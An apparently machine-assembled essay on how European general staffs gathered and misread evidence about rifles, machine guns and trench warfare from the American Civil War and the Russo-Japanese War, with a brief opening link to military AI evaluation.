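# Why armies misread industrial weapons before 1914, and what that means for military AI

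## New weapons, general staffs and how armies learned from other people's wars

In the fifty years or so before the First World War, firearms changed more than they had in several centuries, and European armies tried to find out what the changes meant. They sent officers to observe other countries' wars, beginning with the American Civil War of 1861–65. They fired new rifles at targets and counted the hits. Every year they held exercises with thousands of men, and in the winter staff officers fought imaginary campaigns on maps.

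The historian Michael Howard wrote of August 1914 that "every major belligerent power at once took the offensive," a line quoted in an essay from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy. Historians usually estimate that about 27,000 French soldiers died on 22 August alone. By the autumn, the survivors on the Western Front were living in trenches.

According to *Warfare 1914-1918*, an article in the scholarly encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, the new weapons had led every army to re-examine its tactics before the war, and each had worked out some way of combining artillery fire with infantry attack. Howard thought the worst losses came more from inefficiency, inexperience and the difficulty of coordinating fire and movement on such a scale than from bad doctrine. Heavy casualties therefore do not prove that an army misread the evidence. To show that, one has to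 trace how far a particular piece of evidence spread.

Armed forces now judge AI systems in similar ways, using tests before fielding, other countries' wars, war games and some combat of their own. In *World War I*, a history for serving officers and policymakers, Lacey and Jones (2026) think AI and other new technologies are changing warfare at a pace that rivals the early twentieth century's. If they are right, evidence may again accumulate faster than armies act on it.

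### What changed between 1850 and 1914

The infantryman of the early nineteenth century carried a smoothbore musket. He could fire three or four shots a minute towards an approaching unit, but had little hope of hitting a particular man beyond 100 metres. Rifles already existed, with grooves inside the barrel that spun the bullet and kept it on line. But the soldier had to pound a tight-fitting ball down those grooves, which cut his rate of fire to about one shot a minute, according to HistoryNet.

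The Minié, a French bullet of the late 1840s, solved this problem. It dropped loosely down the barrel and expanded into the grooves when the powder went off. Rifled muskets firing it loaded as quickly as smoothbores and could hit a small target at 200 yards (about 180 metres). The American Battlefield Trust's *Small Arms Across Three Wars* puts the effective range of the Springfield Model 1855, the first American weapon of the type, at 300 yards.

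It still had to be loaded from the muzzle, which is awkward to do lying down. A breech-loader opens at the rear, so a soldier can reload while lying behind a bank. Prussia adopted a breech-loader, the needle gun, in the 1840s, and in 1866 its infantry fired roughly five shots a minute at Austrians who mostly carried muzzle-loaders. France responded with the Chassepot, which had a much longer range. At St Privat in August 1870, the Prussian Guard took its worst losses from French rifles at 1,200 metres and more, and almost 30 per cent of its infantry were killed or wounded that day.

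In 1886 France adopted a rifle that used a nitrocellulose propellant, which made almost no smoke. Black powder had covered firing lines in white smoke that hid the target and gave away the shooter. Dieter Storz, in 1914-1918-online's *Rifles* (2014), dates the rifles of the First World War to between 1886 and 1903. They typically held five cartridges in a magazine, and a soldier worked a bolt by hand to load each one. The better propellant also flattened the bullet's path. The pointed German bullet of the 1900s, fired at a target 700 metres away, never rose above 1.85 metres, so it could hit a tall man standing anywhere along the way. The German bullet of 1888 had climbed to 3.8 metres over that distance.

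British regulars were famous for firing these rifles at 15 rounds a minute, according to the Canadian War Museum's *Rifles*. The reference page *Weapons of War* puts the norm for ordinary wartime soldiers at perhaps eight to twelve, with accuracy assured only to about 600 metres.

Hiram Maxim, an American-born inventor, built the first automatic firearm in 1883, using the energy of each shot to load the next. Machine guns could in theory fire over 500 rounds a minute, but in combat crews fired about 250, in bursts, according to Paul Cornish of the Imperial War Museum (*Machine Gun*, 1914-1918-online, 2015). Within 600 metres a crew could lay a line of fire that never rose above head height. At longer range the bullets fell on an oval patch of ground.

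Artillery changed last. Older field guns rolled back with every shot, and the crew had to push them forward and aim again. Quick-firing guns absorbed the recoil and stayed in place. In 1897 France adopted a 75-millimetre quick-firing field gun that became the model for other armies. A good crew could fire about fifteen aimed rounds a minute at targets several kilometres away. Shells had also improved. The Warsaw banker Jan Bloch wrote in *Is War Now Impossible?* (1899) that a shrapnel shell scattered 37 bullets in 1870 and 340 in the late 1890s.

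### A sum, for illustration

If attackers walk across open ground towards a line of defenders at 100 metres a minute, the number of rounds each defender can fire at them is the effective range divided by the walking speed, times the rate of fire. Against a musket effective at 100 metres and firing three rounds a minute, the attackers are in danger for one minute and face 3 rounds per defender. Against a magazine rifle effective at 600 metres and firing twelve rounds a minute, they are in danger for six minutes and face 72. This 24-fold increase is the product of a sixfold increase in range and a fourfold increase in rate of fire.

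Round figures for the other weapons give this:

| Weapon | Effective range | Rounds a minute | Minutes under fire | Rounds fired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothbore musket | 100 m | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Rifled musket | 275 m | 3 | 2¾ | about 8 |
| Needle gun | 300 m | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| Magazine rifle | 600 m | 12 | 6 | 72 |
| Machine gun | 600 m | 250 | 6 | 1,500 |

The machine gun in the last row fires far more rounds than a rifle, but armies had few of them in 1914. Storz gives an average of two for every thousand riflemen. At that ratio, the rifles fire 72,000 rounds during the attack and the machine guns add 3,000, or about 4 per cent. This understates the machine gun's effect, because its crew could hold it on a fixed line while frightened riflemen fired anywhere, but it may help explain why the magazine rifle worried people in the 1890s more than the Maxim did.

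The sum is crude, and most of the factors missing from it favour the attacker. German calculations of the 1900s allowed only four or five aimed rounds a minute at these distances, which would bring the 72 down to about 29. Most of those rounds would miss. When Italian soldiers fired rapidly from 500 metres at a plate one metre high and thirty metres wide, judging the distance by eye, 11 per cent of their bullets hit it.

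Unlike the plate, real attackers lie down, use folds in the ground and go forward in short rushes while their own guns and rifles force the defenders' heads down, which soldiers call suppression. Nerves matter at least as much. At St Privat the Guard suffered least at 500 to 600 metres, where in theory it should have suffered most. Observers of several wars noticed something similar, and usually explained it by saying that defenders under heavy fire stopped aiming and shot high. At Spion Kop in South Africa, in January 1900, British and Boer firing lines lay 250 metres apart for hours. The British attacking force of about 2,700 men lost 761 killed and wounded over more than eighteen hours.

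Trevor Dupuy, an American military historian, tried in the 1960s to score weapons more carefully. His Theoretical Lethality Index multiplies rate of fire, targets per strike, range, accuracy and reliability, assuming ideal conditions and unlimited ammunition, according to The Dupuy Institute's *What Is The Relationship Between Rate of Fire and Military Effectiveness?* (2016). Vital City's *How Modern Bullets Maximize Lethality* reports a version in which a flintlock musket could in theory kill 43 people an hour, a Minié rifle 102 and a 1903 Springfield magazine rifle 495. The magazine rifle therefore scores under twelve times as high as the flintlock, about half the ratio calculated above. The index rates a weapon for an hour's firing and does not include how long a man takes to walk through its range. Both methods clearly show that infantry weapons became more lethal.

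Contemporaries did similar arithmetic and reached opposite conclusions. Bloch reported an estimate that 100 men in a trench would put out of action 336 of 400 attackers while they crossed a zone of fire 300 yards wide. With the rifle in the example, that is about one hit for every ten rounds, roughly what the Italians managed against their plate. The estimate applies a firing-range hit rate to a battlefield, and Spion Kop suggests that rate was far too high for a single rush. But Bloch's larger forecast holds up very well. He said that "everybody will be entrenched in the next war" and expected terrible slaughter at first, because commanders would attack as if nothing had changed, followed by a stalemate.

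Ferdinand Foch, who taught strategy and tactics at the French staff college and later commanded the Allied armies, thought that better firearms helped the attacker. In *The Principles of War*, lectures he published in 1903, he set 2,000 attackers against 1,000 defenders. If everyone fires one shot a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets than the defenders. If everyone fires ten, they fire 10,000 more. But the ratio is two to one in both cases, and each attacker now faces five bullets a minute instead of half a bullet. Foch also assumed that men crossing a field shoot as often and as well as men lying behind a bank. In one Austrian field-firing experiment, the defenders hit with 32 per cent of their shots and the attackers, advancing by rushes, with 23 per cent. When the attackers fired on the move, the defenders hit with 51 per cent and the attackers with 20 per cent. Foch was right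 that an attacker chooses where to strike and can bring more rifles and guns to that spot.

### Who collected the evidence

Foch taught officers bound for the general staff, the body of trained officers who plan wars, gather intelligence and write an army's doctrine. He traced Prussia's general staff to the Prussians' close study of Napoleon's battles. Other armies copied it after Prussia's victories of 1866 and 1870–71, although Britain and the United States had no proper general staff until the 1900s.

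Doctrine is the official account of how a force intends to fight, and it shapes training and equipment. Armies with nearly identical weapons could have very different doctrines. According to 1914-1918-online, German gunners in 1914 tried to silence the enemy's guns so that their own infantry could advance, while French gunners tried to pin down the enemy's infantry before a decisive charge. The German method worked better in the opening battles.

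General staffs had four main ways of finding out whether their doctrine would work, including military observers and field trials. A military observer is an officer whose army sends him to watch another country's war and report home; an attaché does this from an embassy. Observers saw real fighting, but only as much as their hosts allowed. In a field trial, troops test a weapon or method under controlled conditions before the army adopts it. Trials, such as the Italian and Austrian ones, produced numbers, but the troops did not face the fear of battle.

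Manoeuvres were large peacetime exercises with real troops, blank ammunition and umpires who decided who won each clash. A war game is a simulated conflict in which players make decisions and rules or umpires determine the results. The method of determining the results, human or computed, is called adjudication. Prussian officers had played war games on maps with dice since the 1820s.

Foch distrusted much of this peacetime evidence. He argued that if an army re-fought the Battle of the Alma on manoeuvres, the umpires would have to award the victory to the Russians because their position was so strong, yet the French had won there in 1854. He thought such evidence showed only the effect of material things, since nobody can reproduce morale on an exercise. He had a point about exercises fought with blank cartridges. But an officer who accepted his argument could use it to dismiss any firing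 result that counted against attacking, and had no obvious way of knowing when he was wrong to do so.

### Six steps from evidence to practice

Evidence from a foreign battlefield passes through six steps before it changes how an infantry company behaves, and it can be lost at any of them.

1. Seeing: somebody is in the right place and notices what the weapon did.
2. Reporting: he writes it down, and the report reaches people who can use it.
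3. Interpreting: the staff works out what the report means for its own army. Foch's argument about the Alma belongs here.
4. Deciding: someone with authority changes the doctrine, or declines to. Younger British officers pressed for indirect fire, that is, shelling from behind cover at targets the gunners cannot see, and their seniors overruled them.
5. Equipping: a government pays and factories deliver. An army can believe in machine guns and own very few.
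6. Training: the troops practise until they can do the new thing under fire. Howard's explanation of the 1914 losses puts much of the trouble here.

The steps need not happen in this order, and an army can go back to an earlier one. If an army misreads the evidence, completing all six does not help, because it only trains its soldiers well in the wrong methods.

Soldiers call a lesson "identified" when someone records it and "learned" only when practice changes. Jonathan Bailey, a historian and retired British general, argued that foreign officers and journalists at the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 identified almost every tactical lesson of the war, but that armies often ignored them. The Modern War Institute essay reconsiders his argument. British artillery officers knew the case for indirect fire after 1905, but the artillery took about ten years to change its practice. A senior gunner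 who had helped to block indirect fire was among those who rewrote the army's methods in 1915.

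## European observers of the American Civil War

The American Civil War (1861–1865) began when slave-holding states in the South tried to leave the United States and form a Confederacy, and ended with the victory of the North, or Union. Nearly three million men fought, and as many as 620,000 died. Most of the infantry carried rifled muskets, and in the last year the two armies in Virginia faced each other from trenches around the town of Petersburg. Many later readers thought this resembled the Western Front of fifty years later, and that European armies had been foolish to ignore it. Michael Somerville (2020), in *Lessons From the U.S. Civil War*, traces the accusation to two British military writers of the 1930s, Basil Liddell Hart and J. F. C. Fuller, and thinks it is largely a myth.

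Several European armies sent officers to observe the American Civil War, and at least one of these officers described the trench fighting very well. But they mostly went to study narrow questions, and the staffs at home soon turned their attention to other wars.

### What the observers went to find out

In early 1863 the Prussian general staff wanted to know what the new rifled cannon did to fortresses, so Prussia sent Justus Scheibert, a thirty-one-year-old captain and expert on fortification, to America. According to The Gettysburg Compiler's *Justus Scheibert and International Observation of the Civil War* (2014), his instructions told him to study the effect of the guns' fire on "earth, masonry, and iron", and the use of armour on land and at sea. He spent seven months in America, nearly all of them with the Confederates, whom he admired. He served on the staff of the cavalry commander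 J. E. B. Stuart and saw the battles of Chancellorsville and Gettysburg and the siege of Charleston harbour. He concluded that earthworks stood up to the new guns far better than masonry did.

The British had a more pressing reason to study the war, because they thought they might have to fight the Union themselves. This seemed quite possible, especially after an American warship took two Confederate envoys off a British steamer in late 1861, and the fighting would have reached Canada. Trevor Cox (2015) argues in *The American Civil War and the British Imperial Dilemma* that London had thought Canada fairly secure before the war and that the growth of Union forces destroyed this confidence. In 1862 the British commander in North America sent three officers to visit the Union's Army of the Potomac, the forts around Washington and foundries across the North. They reported mainly on artillery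 and technology. In 1864 the war secretary authorised a second mission by an engineer, Gallwey, and a gunner, Alderson, who reported mainly on artillery and fortifications.

Guns, forts and foundries were sensible subjects for officers assessing an army they might soon have to fight, but a report on them could not contain much about how infantry behaved under rifle fire.

Even on weapons the evidence was muddled. According to Somerville, the visiting British gunners saw little unusual in American practice and found the munitions factories more useful. The long range of rifled cannon mattered little in the thick woods, and many US gunners preferred the smoothbore 12-pounder Napoleon because it was deadlier at close range. Breech-loading cannon seemed too unreliable for a campaign. The US Army gave up on an early machine gun, the Agar, in 1862. An army that copied these choices would have slowed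 its own rearmament. Britain instead decided in 1863 to give rifled guns to all its field and horse artillery, and was later quick to adopt the Gatling and the Maxim.

Ferdinand Lecomte, a Swiss staff officer who had observed the Italian war of 1859, visited the United States in 1862 and published a widely read report. In a later history he listed the American achievements that had impressed him, among them repeating rifles, Gatling guns, rapid railway building and a new infantry shovel. Yet he thought the war had produced nothing worth imitating in organisation, discipline or large manoeuvres. In strategy, he believed it had only confirmed the principles of Antoine-Henri Jomini, the theorist from whom most officers of the time learned Napoleon's methods.

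The French war minister waited until 1864 to send Lieutenant-Colonel François de Chanal and Captain Pierre Guzman, who spent more than six months visiting camps, arsenals, foundries and the Army of the Potomac. Guzman's report became the basis of a book published under de Chanal's name and of a study that the War Ministry commissioned from F. P. Vigo Roussillon, a professor at the staff college. Both writers admired the spirit of the volunteers and the supply of armies by rail, but had a low opinion of American tactics. In *The Military Legacy of the Civil War*, an essay on what each European power learned from the conflict, the historian Hugh Dubrulle interprets them as believing that new technology had made armies more powerful without upsetting traditional ideas of how to fight.

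Austria got its information almost by accident, from Captain Boleslawsky, a former Austrian officer serving the Habsburg emperor of Mexico. In September 1864 he sent Vienna a detailed report, with samples and an album of 46 photographs. He covered signals, telegraphs, railways, mines, artillery, balloons, photography, clothing and soldiers' packs. Dubrulle found no evidence of how the army received the report, apart from an article on railway bridges that drew on it, and few officers subscribed to the journal that published the article.

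None of these officers seems to have had orders to find out how infantry could attack men armed with rifles. European staffs cared a great deal about that question, but they expected to answer it by studying wars in Europe.

### A war of shovel and axe

Scheibert went well beyond his instructions. His studies, translated as *A Prussian Observes the American Civil War* (2001), cover strategy, cavalry, medicine and navies as well as engineering, and often compare American practice with German. He divided the war's tactics into three periods. In 1861 the armies were still developing their methods. In 1862 and 1863 they attacked in successive lines of infantry behind a thick screen of skirmishers, and he noticed that the lines tended to bunch together until nobody could manoeuvre them. From 1864 the Confederates in Virginia could do little except defend, and the fighting came to "resemble a siege,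 a war of shovel and axe". Dubrulle thinks this passage sounds very much like a description of the First World War.

Two things weakened Scheibert's account as a warning. He had gone home before the spring of 1864, so his account of the war's last year must have relied on what other people told him or wrote. He also argued that Robert E. Lee, the Confederate commander, dug in because he had too few men to do anything else. A staff officer in Berlin who expected to have plenty of men could accept all of this and see no reason to expect trenches in his own next war. Scheibert himself still preferred a decision in the open field.

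He was otherwise well suited to report on the war. He wrote fluently, his superiors thought highly of him, and he lectured to officers as well as reporting to the general staff. His work shaped German ideas of the American war more than anyone else's. But he repeatedly told readers that American conditions were very different from Europe's, and that the Americans, at their best, fought much like Prussians. Readers who believed both claims had little reason to study the Americans.

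### The "armed mobs" remark

The popular explanation for Prussian indifference is contempt. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the Prussian general staff, supposedly dismissed the war as "two armed mobs chasing each other around the country", from which nobody could learn anything. *German observations and evaluations of the US Civil War*, subtitled "a study in lessons not learned", cites the remark as proof of a grave German misjudgment, although it describes the remark as alleged in the same sentence.

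Moltke may never have made the "armed mobs" remark. The blog post *von Moltke's "armed mobs"* (2008) traces the quotation through several well-known historians and finds no original source. Fuller paraphrased it without a reference, and the popular historian Bruce Catton wrote only that Moltke was "supposed to have said" it. William T. Sherman, the Union general, met Moltke after the war and refused to believe that he was "such an ass as to say that". In April 1891, just after Moltke's death, an American journalist reported that Kaiser Wilhelm II had denied the story and said that every German officer had to study the American campaigns. This is weak evidence, because the young Kaiser may only have been polite to an American reporter. Moltke's conversation with George McClellan, who had led the Union advance on Richmond in 1862, is stronger evidence. By McClellan's account, Moltke knew that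 campaign well enough to discuss how the army and navy had worked together in it. Moltke's own staff had also asked for Scheibert's mission.

According to the closing chapter of a 1997 essay collection, *The American Civil War and the German Wars of Unification*, the story is probably apocryphal, but such opinions were widespread among Prussia's military leaders in the early 1860s. Scheibert, an admirer of the South, called the Union army an "armed mob" that President Lincoln was not capable of turning into a proper force.

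### Different conditions, and two nearer wars

Even European officers who felt no contempt for the Americans could decide that the war did not apply to their own armies. In America, medium-sized armies operated across a huge, thinly settled country, whereas in 1859 more than 350,000 French, Sardinian and Austrian soldiers had fought in Lombardy, which is about the size of New Hampshire. American volunteers also learned to fight by fighting, and Europeans tended to blame the volunteers' lack of skill for the long run of indecisive battles.

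Charles Chesney, a British officer, had written a history of the Virginia campaigns while the war was still going on. In the preface to his *Essays in Military Biography* (1874), he complained that people were unfairly judging the Americans by the blunders of their first months, and that comparison with "late events on the Continent" had made their war seem less impressive than it was. He blamed the indecisive battles on a shortage of cavalry and on the refusal of beaten troops to break up and run, and did not mention rifles or trenches.

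Prussia beat Austria in seven weeks in 1866, and in 1870–71 it beat France, destroying the main French armies within a few months. Governments that had been slow to reform now did so quickly. Austria adopted Prussian organisation and tactics, France rebuilt its army on the Prussian pattern after 1871, and Russia introduced universal liability for military service in 1874. France's official studies of the American war might have had more effect if the defeat of 1870 had not come first. The republican leader Léon Gambetta drew on the American example when he improvised a mass army that winter, but he failed, which probably did not help its reputation. The Germans, understandably, thought they had more to learn from their own victories than from the American war.

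European officers worried about attacking modern rifles also had a good technical reason to look first at the Franco-Prussian War. Both sides in that war used breech-loaders, which every major European army had by 1870, whereas only a small share of American infantry had carried them. The war did provide alarming evidence, since the Prussian Guard lost heavily at St Privat, but the Prussians won that battle and the campaign.

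The Civil War showed for four years what happened when both armies held together after the first great battles and both governments kept replacing the men they lost. The short wars could not show this. Chesney came close to making this point when he praised the beaten side for retiring in good order, but he meant it as a compliment to American soldiers, and anyone could read it without thinking about the next European war.

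### Luvaas and Dubrulle

In *The Military Legacy of the Civil War* (1959), the American historian Jay Luvaas concluded that the war never had a direct influence on European doctrine. He found that many observers had written perceptive accounts, but that Europeans set the American experience aside whenever it conflicted with opinion at home or with a more recent war. He thought most of those who studied the war after 1870 wanted to confirm principles they already held.

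Dubrulle accepts the conclusion but objects that Luvaas judged the observers by whether they had grasped that rifled weapons would transform tactics and fortification, as though any observer could have seen this on the battlefield. Dubrulle argues that officers form lessons from both what they see and what they need to know, and that Luvaas paid too little attention to their needs. European armies already knew from their own wars what rifles could do. They were also willing to change a great deal when they had a reason, as they showed after 1866 and 1870. In 1865 nobody could have known that the American war was a better guide to the future than the European ones.

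Historians still disagree about what the war's weapons proved, which helps Dubrulle's case. Paddy Griffith, who taught at Sandhurst, the British military academy, called the Civil War the last Napoleonic war. He argued that infantry decided its battles at ranges a smoothbore musket could have managed, that the average soldier shot badly, and that poor leadership explained the stalemates. Edward Hagerman saw the origins of modern warfare in it. Stephen Sears, reviewing both men's books for American Heritage in *The American Civil War And The Origins Of Modern Warfare*, sides mostly with Hagerman. He points out that at Fredericksburg in 1862 no Union soldier got within a hundred yards of the Confederates behind their stone wall. But he concedes that in the Wilderness in 1864 men could not see twenty yards and the new rifles made little difference. If Griffith is even half right, an observer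 who went home in 1863 thinking that the rifle had changed less than people expected had some reason to think so.

Dubrulle's objection is less persuasive about trenches. Both armies in Virginia finished the war behind earthworks, a fact that officers did not have to construct. They had to judge whether their own armies would end up doing the same, and the wars of 1866 and 1870–71 were a poor guide to that.

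Some British officers judged the war fairly well. The 1871 infantry manual was the first to include a drill for digging shelter trenches. The commander-in-chief, the Duke of Cambridge, whom historians often portray as an enemy of reform, had insisted on it. The manuals of the 1880s told infantry attacking a European enemy to keep three paces apart. Somerville cites both as evidence that the army was paying attention, and he is probably right, but they do not refute Luvaas, because the spacing was a response to the breech-loader and British troops had already dug trenches outside Sebastopol in the 1850s. American influence is easiest to find in the cavalry. In the 1870s the Russian staff officer N. N. Sukhotin used American examples to argue for long-distance raids, and thoughtful British cavalrymen took from the same war the idea of mounted infantry, who rode to the fight and dismounted to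 shoot.

### The British revival

For about fifteen years after 1871, British officers studied mainly the Prussians. Garnet Wolseley, who had visited the Confederate army in 1862, did most to change that. By 1882 he was adjutant-general, one of the most senior posts in the army. Bruce Cohen (2011), in a thesis, credits him with giving the Civil War a key role in officer training. In 1889 Wolseley made G. F. R. Henderson an instructor at Sandhurst because of his book about Fredericksburg. Henderson then taught at the Staff College from 1892 to 1899.

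Henderson thought that Britain, which had no conscription, would have to fight its next European war with volunteers, so its officers should study a war fought by volunteers. In the 1860s, Europeans had cited the volunteers as a reason to ignore the war. The facts had not changed in thirty years, but British officers now had a different problem, as we would expect if Dubrulle is right.

Henderson taught by putting his students in the place of a commander who had to decide with poor information and tired troops. He wanted to train their judgment, and cared more about morale and leadership than about rules. He lectured on the Wilderness in 1894, but his most famous book, published in 1898, was a life of the Confederate general Stonewall Jackson, who died in May 1863, a year before the trench warfare in Virginia. Its readers got an excellent account of bold marches and attacks on an enemy's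 weak point, but not of the fighting at Petersburg. In 1911 another British writer, Eric Sheppard, praised Jackson for stripping the rest of his line to mass every available man at the decisive spot. Foch was teaching something similar in Paris. Fuller, as an instructor at the Staff College in the 1920s, wanted to drop Henderson's book as a principal text because he thought it had produced narrow-minded soldiers.

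British officers could learn about the need to dig in without reading Henderson. A popular textbook of 1896, which Somerville quotes, forecast battles lasting more than a day, slow frontal attacks on very strong positions, and "a judicious use of the spade", all without mentioning America.

Most of the American evidence reached the European staffs, but they dismissed it as describing a different kind of war from their own. Boleslawsky's report may never have been interpreted at all. The British recovered part of the evidence in the 1890s but then lost much of its value in training. Henderson admitted that few officers outside the Staff College read his *Jackson*, and after he died in 1903 the college's study of the war increasingly became cramming for examinations.

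## Foreign observers in the Russo-Japanese War, 1904–05

In February 1904 Japanese torpedo boats attacked the Russian fleet at Port Arthur, a fortified harbour in southern Manchuria, and Japan and Russia fought for control of Manchuria and Korea until September 1905. Both armies had magazine rifles, machine guns and barbed wire, and the Russians had quick-firing field guns. European staffs had dismissed the American Civil War as a war fought by volunteers in a half-empty country. They found this war harder to dismiss, because German officers had taught the Japanese army its tactics and Russia was a European great power. Tachikawa Kyoichi, in *フランスから見た日露戦争* ("The Russo-Japanese War Seen from France"), regards it as the first war in over thirty years between the regular armies of modern states. For France, the war also set its ally, Russia, against an army taught by its enemy, Germany.

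Some analysts at first played the war down as a regional conflict with a surprising result, according to *The Russo-Japanese War and World History*, but the general staffs took it seriously. *Aspects of the Russo-Japanese War* (Lone and Towle, 1998) shows that Britain's armed forces had never tried so hard to learn from a foreign war. It contains Philip Towle's paper on the British observers and Stewart Lone's on the Japanese army and public.

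### Getting to the front

*The Influence of the Russo-Japanese War on Medical and Engineer Operations* (Milloy, 2014) counts 83 officers from 15 countries who joined the attachés already in place. One of them was John Pershing, who later commanded the American army in France. Britain sent two generals to the Japanese side, William Nicholson and Ian Hamilton, who had just lost their posts in a reform of the War Office. Hamilton considered Nicholson a desk soldier, while Nicholson saw him as a schemer. The younger British officers who had been learning Japanese in Tokyo resented both generals because they expected to go to the front themselves. The two senior British officers with the Russians, Montagu Gerard and W. H. W. Waters, also got on badly.

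In the summer of 1904, the Japanese army kept about forty foreign officers and more than eighty journalists waiting in Tokyo. They were so angry that they boycotted the commander-in-chief's farewell when he left for Manchuria. Towle attributes the delay to a habit of secrecy and to Japan's fear that the British would appear to be running its war. Lone suggests instead that the Japanese commanders were hiding how weak and uncertain they felt. Observers with the Russians could move more freely but faced bureaucratic muddle and filthy living conditions.

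British officers reported to the War Office, which printed a selection of their reports in three volumes as *The Russo-Japanese War* but never printed Gerard's. He died during the campaign, and Towle thinks his reports were among the best by any officer and showed unusual foresight about how warfare would develop. Hamilton published his journal, *A Staff Officer's Scrap-Book*, in two volumes in 1905 and 1907, drawing on a diary now in King's Collections, the archive of King's College London. The foreign secretary and the Japanese minister in London both read the first volume in typescript, and twelve or thirteen pages were cut. The Japanese still thought he had broken their confidence, and made some effort to stop the second volume. A reviewer in *The Spectator* (1907) praised him for checking what he had seen against the accounts of other attachés and the Japanese staff.

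The French staff told its observers in great detail what to look for. In May 1904 it drew up one list of questions for officers with the Japanese and another for officers with the Russians. The first list had eighteen headings. It began with mobilisation and supply, which was natural in an army that blamed its defeat in 1870 partly on a botched mobilisation, and ended with tactics. The only mention of machine guns in either list was the question "Machine guns?", under artillery in the second. On heavy guns the staff asked only whether the armies had any. Tachikawa wonders whether the staff expected to learn nothing from Russian and Japanese tactics, or put them last because observers would write about them anyway. The observers did write about tactics, and also about machine guns.

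### Nanshan, Port Arthur and Mukden

Nanshan is a low hill on the neck of land leading to Port Arthur. On 26 May 1904 some 3,000 Russians held it with trenches, mines, barbed wire and machine guns, and a Japanese army of about 35,000 attacked it from the front for most of the day without breaking in. Towards evening a Japanese division waded through the shallow sea past the end of the wire, and the Russians withdrew. Their general had a much larger force close behind but barely used it. Counts of the Japanese killed and wounded range from a little over 4,000 to about 6,000. The Russians lost perhaps 1,500.

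Hardly any foreign officers saw the fighting at Nanshan. Most of those accredited to Japan were still in Tokyo, and Hamilton had gone to a different army. The observers' accounts of the battle must have come largely from Japanese officers and from walking over the ground afterwards.

At Port Arthur the Japanese tried to storm the Russian forts in August 1904 and lost about 15,000 men in a few days. They then dug their way forward and brought over very heavy howitzers from Japan's coastal forts. In December, after more assaults with heavy losses, they took a hill that overlooked the harbour and used it to direct fire on the Russian fleet. The garrison surrendered on 2 January 1905. Historians usually put Japanese losses in the siege at about 58,000 killed and wounded and Russian losses at about 30,000, not counting the men who surrendered.

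The siege appalled the British war correspondents, who wrote frankly about it in their books, which the Japanese could not censor. Nordlund (2013), in *The Spirit of the Age*, finds that they nevertheless thought a modern society should train itself to bear such losses, and did not argue for avoiding war.

The battle of Mukden lasted from late February to 10 March 1905. Valery Havard, an American army surgeon with the Russians, estimated that 800,000 men fought on a line 80 miles long, though historians usually put the number nearer 600,000. Some of the Japanese armies held the Russians in front while another marched round their western flank. The Russian commander, Aleksey Kuropatkin, had the larger force but seems to have believed throughout the war that he was heavily outnumbered, and he retreated. The Japanese captured Havard. In his report he described Russian ambulance columns in disorder,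 line officers who neglected them, and doctors who had no authority over the transport of their patients. Hamilton missed this battle too, and on 4 March was in Tokyo for an audience with the Emperor.

| Battle | Japanese losses | Russian losses | Japanese losses per Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanshan, May 1904 | about 5,000 | about 1,500 | 3.3 |
| Liaoyang, August–September 1904 | 20,000 | 18,000 | 1.1 |
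| Port Arthur, August 1904–January 1905 | 58,000 | 30,000 | 1.9 |
| Mukden, February–March 1905 | over 70,000 | about 90,000 | 0.8 |

The Japanese again turned the Russian flank at Liaoyang. The figures for that battle come from Milloy. The Russian figure for Mukden includes many thousands of prisoners.

### Two readings of a Japanese victory

The Japanese attacked in all four battles and won them all, though they lost more men than the Russians in three. RealClearHistory's *Japan's Opening Volley* (2018) rejects the idea that European generals were simply ignorant of this war. An officer who came home and wrote that infantry could still attack entrenched riflemen, if it accepted the losses, was right.

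The Japanese usually won by outflanking the Russians. They suffered their heaviest proportional losses at Nanshan and Port Arthur, where they had the least room to do so. At Nanshan they were able to wade past the wire because the Russian line ended at a beach, and at Port Arthur heavy howitzers contributed much to their victory. At Liaoyang and Mukden the Russians withdrew because they feared for their flanks and their railway.

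A rough calculation suggests why this mattered in Europe. If 600,000 men from both sides held 80 miles at Mukden, there were 7,500 men to the mile. If France and Germany each fielded 1.25 million men at the same density, they would fill more than 300 miles, about twice the length of their shared frontier, and leave no open flank. German planners understood this, and it was one reason they meant to march through Belgium. But the turning movements in Manchuria did not prove that such a march would work against an enemy with a dense railway network behind him.

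The Japanese also concealed how exhausted their army was, and knowing this might have made the foreign officers more cautious. According to Lone, Yamagata Aritomo, the chief of staff, recognised after Mukden that the army could not go on and that Russia might send another half a million men. He wanted the prime minister to tell the public that Japan was seeking peace for financial reasons and to leave out the army's exhaustion, but the prime minister refused. The foreign observers tended to exaggerate Japan's strength. They saw its army win by attacking but did not know that the attacks had nearly ruined it.

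### Britain: open order, big guns and the lance

The British navy made the clearest use of an observer's report. Captain William Pakenham watched the battle of August 1904 from the Japanese flagship and reported that the ships fought at very long range and that their shooting improved once each gun's crew aimed independently. Admiral John Fisher, who was then planning the battleship *Dreadnought*, accepted the first point and rejected the second, because he wanted one control position to direct all the guns. His critics could fairly accuse him of picking the evidence that suited him, but adopting both of Pakenham's conclusions would have made the British fleet worse. Towle points out that Fisher was right on both counts, since all effective naval gunnery in the First World War was centrally controlled.

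The British army learned smaller lessons from the war, such as the value of the hand grenade. Its observers with the Japanese had seen soldiers improvise grenades in the trenches, and Britain adopted its own grenade in 1908 but made very few before 1914.

The observers with both armies agreed closely on infantry tactics. Two British officers on the Japanese side, Tulloch and Hart-Synnot, and two on the Russian side, Gerard and Holman, all reported that the infantry had spread out to survive, which fitted what the British had learned from the Boers. But officers at home attacked the idea in the service press, preferring to believe that the Japanese had won through courage and turning movements. Towle thinks the home officers' view gradually prevailed and that soldiers suffered for it in 1914. He may overstate this, because British regulars in August 1914 generally attacked in looser order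 than the French did. Still, opinion did shift that way. A year after the Manchurian war, John French, who would command the British army in Belgium and France in 1914, urged officers to study its lessons about firepower and static positions. Milloy cites a historian who thinks French seemed stunned when he met the same conditions.

The angriest argument was about cavalry. After the Boer War, Lord Roberts, the commander-in-chief, stopped lancers from carrying the lance on campaign, and the cavalry manual of 1904 made the rifle the cavalry's main weapon. Cavalry hardly charged at all in Manchuria, and according to an often repeated story, Hamilton wrote that the only thing it could do against entrenched machine guns was cook rice for the infantry. A new manual in 1907 nevertheless put the charge with sword or lance back at the centre of training, and in 1909 the lancer regiments were allowed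 to carry lances in war again.

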